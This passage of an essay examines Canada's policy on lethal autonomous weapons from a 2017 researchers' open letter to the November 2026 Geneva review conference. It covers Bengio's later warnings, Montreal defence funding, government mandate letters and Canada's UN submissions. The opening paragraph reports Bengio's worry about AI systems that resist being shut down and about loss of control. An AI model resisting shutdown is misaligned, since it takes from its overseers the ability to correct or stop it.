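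By 2026 Bengio's public warnings were mostly about AI that escapes human control. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. In the same article he calls for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. *Godfather of AI Yoshua Bengio warns that AI 'could become' a weapon* (Sharma, 2026) reports his warning at Davos in January 2026 that AI could become a weapon of mass destruction. He was especially worried about systems that resist being shut down.

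Yoshua Bengio addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, two months before the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* names three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. It proposes licences for the most advanced AI and independent proof of its safety, but does not mention autonomous weapons. Such controls would not necessarily affect these weapons, since a cheap drone can use a small, ordinary image-recognition program to find a truck. The speech does not contradict Bengio's earlier support for a ban, but the subject had clearly become a lower priority for him.

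### Defence work in Montreal

Military research in Montreal predates the letter. *Politique sur la technologie militaire nuisible* (2021), a policy of McGill's student society, SSMU, describes a McGill laboratory that uses Department of National Defence money to study shock waves from explosions. The Université de Montréal also receives defence money, including two grants that do not pay for weapons. National Defence's *Grants and Contributions* lists one in 2025–26 for policy research and public debate, and another department entry records the second, which is of the same type.

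Mila, the institute Bengio founded, has moved closer to industries that do military business. In 2025 it took on the Toronto company Cohere as a partner (Mila, 2025). Five months later The Logic (2025) reported that the arms company Thales would use Cohere's AI in maintaining Canadian naval ships. In April 2026 Mila (2026) announced a partnership with two Quebec aerospace organisations, which will give its researchers practical problems from the industry to work on. The announcement neither mentions nor rules out military projects.

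Mila's dealings with Cohere and the aerospace industry do not amount to work on autonomous weapons, and repairing ships is very different from choosing targets. But AI research is clearly moving closer to defence, and public money encourages this. *Défendre sans dépendre* (2026), from Obvia, a Quebec research network on AI and society, reports that Ottawa intends to raise public investment in defence research by 85%. U15 Canada (2026), which represents the large research universities, presents AI as a technology with civilian and military uses and wants faster security clearances for researchers. In July 2026, National Defence's *Uncrewed Systems Defence Innovation Secure Hub* (2026) announced a centre for drones and other uncrewed systems at Mirabel, near Montreal.

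The Fonds de recherche du Québec, which had been the university's partner in the Declaration, now promotes research with both civilian and military uses. In February 2026 it brought together 127 people from universities, government, industry and other fields to discuss such research. Its summary (Fonds de recherche du Québec, 2026) acknowledges legitimate worries about offensive technologies, especially among young researchers from abroad, and says that such research needs an institutional ethics framework. The summary does not mention the Declaration or autonomous weapons.

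Mélina Poulin and Nicolas Chartier-Edwards, doctoral students at a Quebec research university, regard this as a betrayal of Canada's claim to ethical AI. In an opinion article in early 2026, they point out that Canada has no law on AI or on autonomous weapons. They also report that LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, urged the government to invest more through BOREALIS, National Defence's innovation bureau, so that start-ups would serve defence needs better. His request is awkward for an organisation that Bengio founded, but it doesn't contradict the 2017 letter, which never opposed all military AI. The criticism about the law is more serious. Without legislation, the limits on a Montreal laboratory that wanted to work on autonomous weapons would be the conditions set by its funders and its university, and any promises its researchers had made.

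Two researchers at Mila and the Université de Montréal would go much further than the letter. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue that AI researchers contribute to and benefit from military systems even when they never work on a weapon. They reject the argument that basic research is neutral, citing an analysis of American defence grants that rewarded lasting ties with the military and the training of students for defence work. They advise colleagues to refuse military money where they can and to organise with others. They admit that direct action may be riskier for international students than for local ones.

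The paper's evidence about grants is American, so it may not apply to Canadian funding. But the paper does show that opposition to military AI continues in Montreal. The paper grew out of discussions, including those of a Mila reading group called Against Military AI. Alexandra Volokhova thanks her supervisor, Bengio, for supporting the work.

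## What Canada did after the letter

The researchers wanted Canada to announce its support for a ban that month, and then to help negotiate one. Canada made no such announcement. It spoke twice at the UN session, in the general debate on 15 November and the next day on how the talks should continue, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Three countries newly called for a ban that week, but Canada was not among them. Trudeau does not appear to have answered the researchers publicly.

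### Reasons to wait

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Shapiro, 2019), a briefing for Canadian parliamentarians, sets out the government's position over the next two years. At the UN General Assembly in 2017, Canada said states needed a "deeper understanding" of these weapons. In May 2018, six months after the open letter, Canada called a ban "premature, given that the technology does not currently exist".

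That was doubtful even then. Shapiro describes the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over a chosen area and attacks radars without human intervention. Its buyers included China, Germany and India. Canada had no official definition of an autonomous weapon, so it may have meant something more advanced, as Britain and France did when they said such weapons did not exist yet. But calling a ban premature is a poor objection anyway, since states banned blinding lasers before armies had widely used them.

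Canada also made the better argument that international humanitarian law already prohibited weapons that make their own decisions, so a ban would add nothing. This account comes from *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020) by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament research institute that wants a treaty. But other governments read the same law differently. In 2018 the United States told the UN expert group that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. If states disagree about whether the law prohibits a weapon, a treaty that settles the question adds a lot.

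### The instruction of December 2019

Trudeau changed course after the 2019 election. In his *Minister of Foreign Affairs Champagne Mandate Letter* of 13 December 2019, he told his new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to work towards an international ban on developing and using "fully autonomous weapons systems". This came close to the researchers' second request and set Canada apart from France, Britain and the United States. It was one of nearly twenty instructions, which also covered Arctic sovereignty, consular help and a campaign for a UN Security Council seat. A week later, Shapiro noted that the government had still not issued a formal statement in favour of a ban.

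Mines Action Canada called the instruction "pretty big news" after years of "waffling". It thought a ban was possible within two or three years if Canadian diplomats had the time, resources and political support to work on it.

An entry in the government's public register, Global Affairs Canada's *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020), records a memorandum to the minister on 12 February 2020 about how to carry out the instruction. Officials sent it for his information and did not ask him for a decision.

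Canada did very little after that. It did not speak at all during a week of online UN sessions in September 2020, according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada’s efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*. Champagne did not focus on the weapons when he explained his priorities that year. Germany took a leading role on the subject in the same months, so the pandemic is only a partial excuse.

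When Marc Garneau replaced Champagne in January 2021, the instruction formally stayed in force, because the Prime Minister of Canada's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Supplementary Mandate Letter* (2021) replaced none of the earlier commitments. It seems to have lapsed under the next minister, Mélanie Joly. Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022) adds that the lapse hardly mattered, since nobody had ever implemented the instruction. The single mandate letter that Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau in 2025, gave his whole cabinet that May does not mention autonomous weapons.

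In Geneva in March 2022, Canada joined the United States, Britain and three other allies in proposing a list of principles and good practices, which Project Ploughshares took to be voluntary. A group of 23 countries, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, backed a different proposal with limits on certain types of weapon. Project Ploughshares saw Canada's choice as a sign that Canada now regarded autonomous weapons as inevitable. That may be too harsh, because a country can want both a ban on fully autonomous weapons and good practices for everything short of them. But Canada was not working for a ban either, so in effect it had sided with its allies.

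### What Canada told the UN

In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241. Canada supported it, along with 163 other states by Canada's count. A year later the Assembly passed another, 79/62, by 166 votes to 3, according to Policy Options, which does not give Canada's vote. These votes are weak evidence of a country's policy. In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly asked governments for their views and created no obligations. It also described the expert group in Geneva, where any state can block an agreement, as the "central and unique forum" for the subject, and Canada welcomed that description.

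Canada said more in its 2024 reply to the request for views, *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It opposed fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would make it hard to trace who was responsible for a decision, and said war should remain "fundamentally a human enterprise". It recognised a binding treaty as one option but found it unclear what gaps in the law a treaty would fill. This was almost the same position Canada had held before December 2019. The submission does not mention the instruction to Champagne.

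Canada's opposition to fully autonomous weapons is weaker than it sounds because of how it defines them. It defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that lacks "appropriate human involvement" and therefore breaks humanitarian law. Every such weapon is already illegal, so a government can oppose them without giving up any weapon it could legally have. The definition depends on how much human involvement is appropriate, which Canada left for states to agree on later.

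Canada's text could be quoted both for and against a drone that searches ten square kilometres for an hour and destroys a truck nobody has seen. Canada says that a weapon must always keep "a degree" of human involvement, and the operator who launched the drone was involved to some degree. In the same text, it also objects to weapons that remove people from part of the "life cycle", which might rule the drone out.

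Canada answers the responsibility gap more clearly, by holding military commanders accountable for all force used under their command, whether by a subordinate or a machine. This would give investigators someone to question about the truck, but it weakens Canada's complaint that responsibility would be hard to trace. It also does not require a commander to have made the particular decision to kill, whereas the Declaration requires both a human decision and human responsibility.

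In the rest of the submission, Canada favours modest steps. It would support a principle prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, although that law already prohibits them. It would also support voluntary exchanges of information about how states review new weapons. It wants autonomous weapons to behave predictably enough that armies can manage the risks much as they do with conventional weapons. Canada's most distinctive concern is bias in the programming, and it reports that Indigenous and civil society groups had warned about harm to women and children.

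Canada has gone into more detail in its working papers for the expert group, which cover algorithmic bias and how to base regulation on humanitarian law. In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, a July 2026 summary of his longer paper for CIGI, Martin considers these real contributions but describes the overall policy as one of "studied ambiguity", because Canada says it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons but avoids concrete support for negotiating one.

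### The human in the loop

The Department of National Defence uses stronger language than the diplomats. Its AI strategy allows minimal human involvement in low-risk uses, but applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop", Reevely reports in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* (2026). A department spokesperson told him that a human can challenge biased data and that somebody remains accountable.

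The Declaration's rule on killing also contains the word "always", and neither text makes an exception for urgency. In military usage, a human "in the loop" authorises each use of force, whereas a human "on the loop" watches the weapon and can stop it. If the strategy uses "in the loop" in this sense, it would forbid the drone from attacking the truck without a new human decision. It would then be stricter than "appropriate human involvement" and at least as strict as the Declaration.

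But Canada's frigates carry the Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The department can reconcile this with the strategy by saying that destroying a missile is not lethal force because nobody is on board. Firing on an attacking aircraft with a pilot would be harder to reconcile. Either an officer must approve the shot, however little time there is, or "in the loop" has a looser meaning than usual. A human in the loop may also contribute very little, like the officer who spends twenty seconds on each name. The phrase requires only that a person take part, whereas the Declaration calls for an informed decision.

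The strategy also falls short of the ban the researchers wanted, because it applies only to Canada's own forces and a later government can rewrite it without asking Parliament. Canada has also signed the non-binding, US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI. Reevely writes that Canada has effectively denied itself weapons that choose whom to kill, while Martin finds no meaningful domestic constraints on them. Reevely is right about the stated policy, but Martin's description is better, since no law would stop a government from reversing it.

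The policy may soon be harder to keep. According to Policy Options, NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise defence and security spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, and Carney has made AI a cabinet portfolio. Reevely asked Cohere, which is seeking defence contracts, whether it would insist on terms to keep its technology out of autonomous weapons. Cohere's spokesperson did not answer directly and referred to the legal and oversight systems of allied governments.

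### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The UN expert group's mandate expired at the convention's review conference in November 2026, so states had to decide what to do next. Martin counts 42 states that wanted to negotiate from the group's draft, the "rolling text", in September 2025, and more than 70, over half of the convention's members, by March 2026. He urged Canada to support the negotiations, arguing that the draft already matched most of what Canada said it wanted. In August the UN and the Red Cross appealed for both bans and restrictions. The Red Cross also asked states to strengthen the draft and to pass a General Assembly resolution on the urgency of negotiations.

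Instead, the draft became weaker, and in September the expert group adopted a report that Løvold calls heavily watered down. He blames the United States and Russia. Seven countries nevertheless proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Canada was not among them. The seven wanted a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish in one year, while the United States proposed five, according to AFP's *Global leaders struggle on whether to regulate ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026).

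Russia held up the opening on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers, Arete News reported that day in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold writes that by Thursday evening delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Another draft sentence would have limited the new agreement mostly to clarifying existing law, with new rules only where necessary.

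On Friday a compromise called a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen. Hardly anyone knew what this meant, since the convention is already a framework with protocols attached. The proposal became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption. France had been seeking support for a similar hybrid. But Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The majority had already given up the guarantee of a binding treaty by the time Russia got the word "negotiate" removed early on Saturday.

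States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. That description is partly justified, because the old mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, not the instrument itself. But states have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding, and a single country can still block it.

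Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible, but the evidence against Russia is much more specific. The evidence against the United States is mainly the five-year timetable and his general statement that both countries gradually weakened the text. His account of the final days does not mention Canada. The result postponed the choice between Canada's stated support for a ban and its allies' wishes. That suited a government unsure what a treaty was for, but it doesn't mean Canada worked for this outcome.

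### How campaigners and analysts judge Canada

Canada's inaction has disappointed Canadian campaigners more than anything it has said. In *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?*, a researcher at Project Ploughshares describes watching eight years of weak engagement by a country with plenty of willing experts. The institute's 2022 article said that Canadian diplomats seldom responded to other states' statements. In August 2026, CIGI published a commentary arguing that middle powers must press for responsible use because the large military powers are losing interest.

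On the other side of the Canadian debate, Leah West, a Carleton University professor and former military officer, told Reevely that limited autonomy is fairly uncontroversial where only combatants are in range. She worries about attacks in places where civilians live, which she thinks current systems cannot handle. She considers the existing laws of war adequate for holding people to account, and would hold responsible whoever let a machine act autonomously. This is a good legal defence of some autonomous weapons, but it conflicts with the Declaration, which protects soldiers as well as civilians from a machine's decision to kill them.

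Daniel Araya of CIGI believes armies will inevitably automate war because AI acts too fast for humans to intervene. He still thinks autonomous weapons may be more dangerous than nuclear ones, and he wants Canada to mediate talks on limiting them. Shapiro warned parliamentarians in 2019 that Canadian troops might face opponents armed with such weapons and would have to adapt.

Military planners have further reasons to be cautious about a ban. *The Strategic and Operational Role of Autonomous Systems* (2026), from the CDA Institute, a Canadian defence association, treats adopting new technology promptly as part of maintaining the country's defences. Its cover shows Canadian sailors in Lithuania preparing an autonomous underwater vehicle. The vehicle is not a weapon, but a badly written treaty might restrict it anyway.

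Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, doubts that a rule on full autonomy would be enough. She told Reevely that even when people approve every strike, software can give them more targets than they have time to assess. A ban only on machines that attack by themselves would not address this problem.

### Whether the researchers changed the policy

The best evidence for the campaign's influence is the order of events. In 2017, Canada had no declared position on a ban, and more than 200 researchers asked for a ban. Two years later, the prime minister told his foreign minister to pursue one. Project Ploughshares mentioned the researchers' letter when it welcomed the decision in *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*.

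No official document connects Canada's policy to the researchers or the Declaration. The mandate letter mentions neither. In it, the Prime Minister of Canada said that the minister's priorities drew heavily on the Liberal election platform, without saying who had put them in the platform. Shapiro's account of Canadian policy does not mention the researchers' letter or the Declaration. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Canada thanked civil society for its research and statements without naming anyone.

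The timing also counts against a direct effect. Six months after receiving the letter, the government dismissed a ban as premature. Its preferred phrase, "appropriate human involvement", comes from the defence policy of June 2017, five months before the letter and a year and a half before the Declaration. In 2024 Canada linked the idea to the UN expert group's guiding principles. National Defence's "always" resembles the Declaration's, but any department wanting to reassure the public might have chosen the same word.

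The wording of the 2019 instruction suggests the influence of the wider international campaign. The researchers wrote about "lethal autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Trudeau referred to the "development and use" of "fully autonomous weapons", the terms the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used for the ban that 29 governments supported by then. The Canadian researchers may have helped that campaign get a hearing in Ottawa, but Trudeau's wording was too common to show who persuaded the Liberals.

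Trudeau may also have had a diplomatic motive. In the same mandate letter, he told Champagne to lead Canada's campaign for a Security Council seat, and a promise on autonomous weapons could have appealed to some of the countries whose votes Canada needed. Canada lost the election for the seat in June 2020 and was silent at the September talks. This is conjecture, and the pandemic also explains part of the silence.

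Canada's later retreat is easier to explain. Project Ploughshares points to the United States, which wanted a flexible code of conduct, and to National Defence, which seemed keener than the foreign ministry to keep its options open. Canada and the United States also defend North American airspace together through NORAD, whose American commander wanted to use new AI. The joint paper of March 2022 fits this explanation well.

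The February 2020 memorandum might show whether the researchers' arguments reached the minister, but the government has published only its title and filing details.
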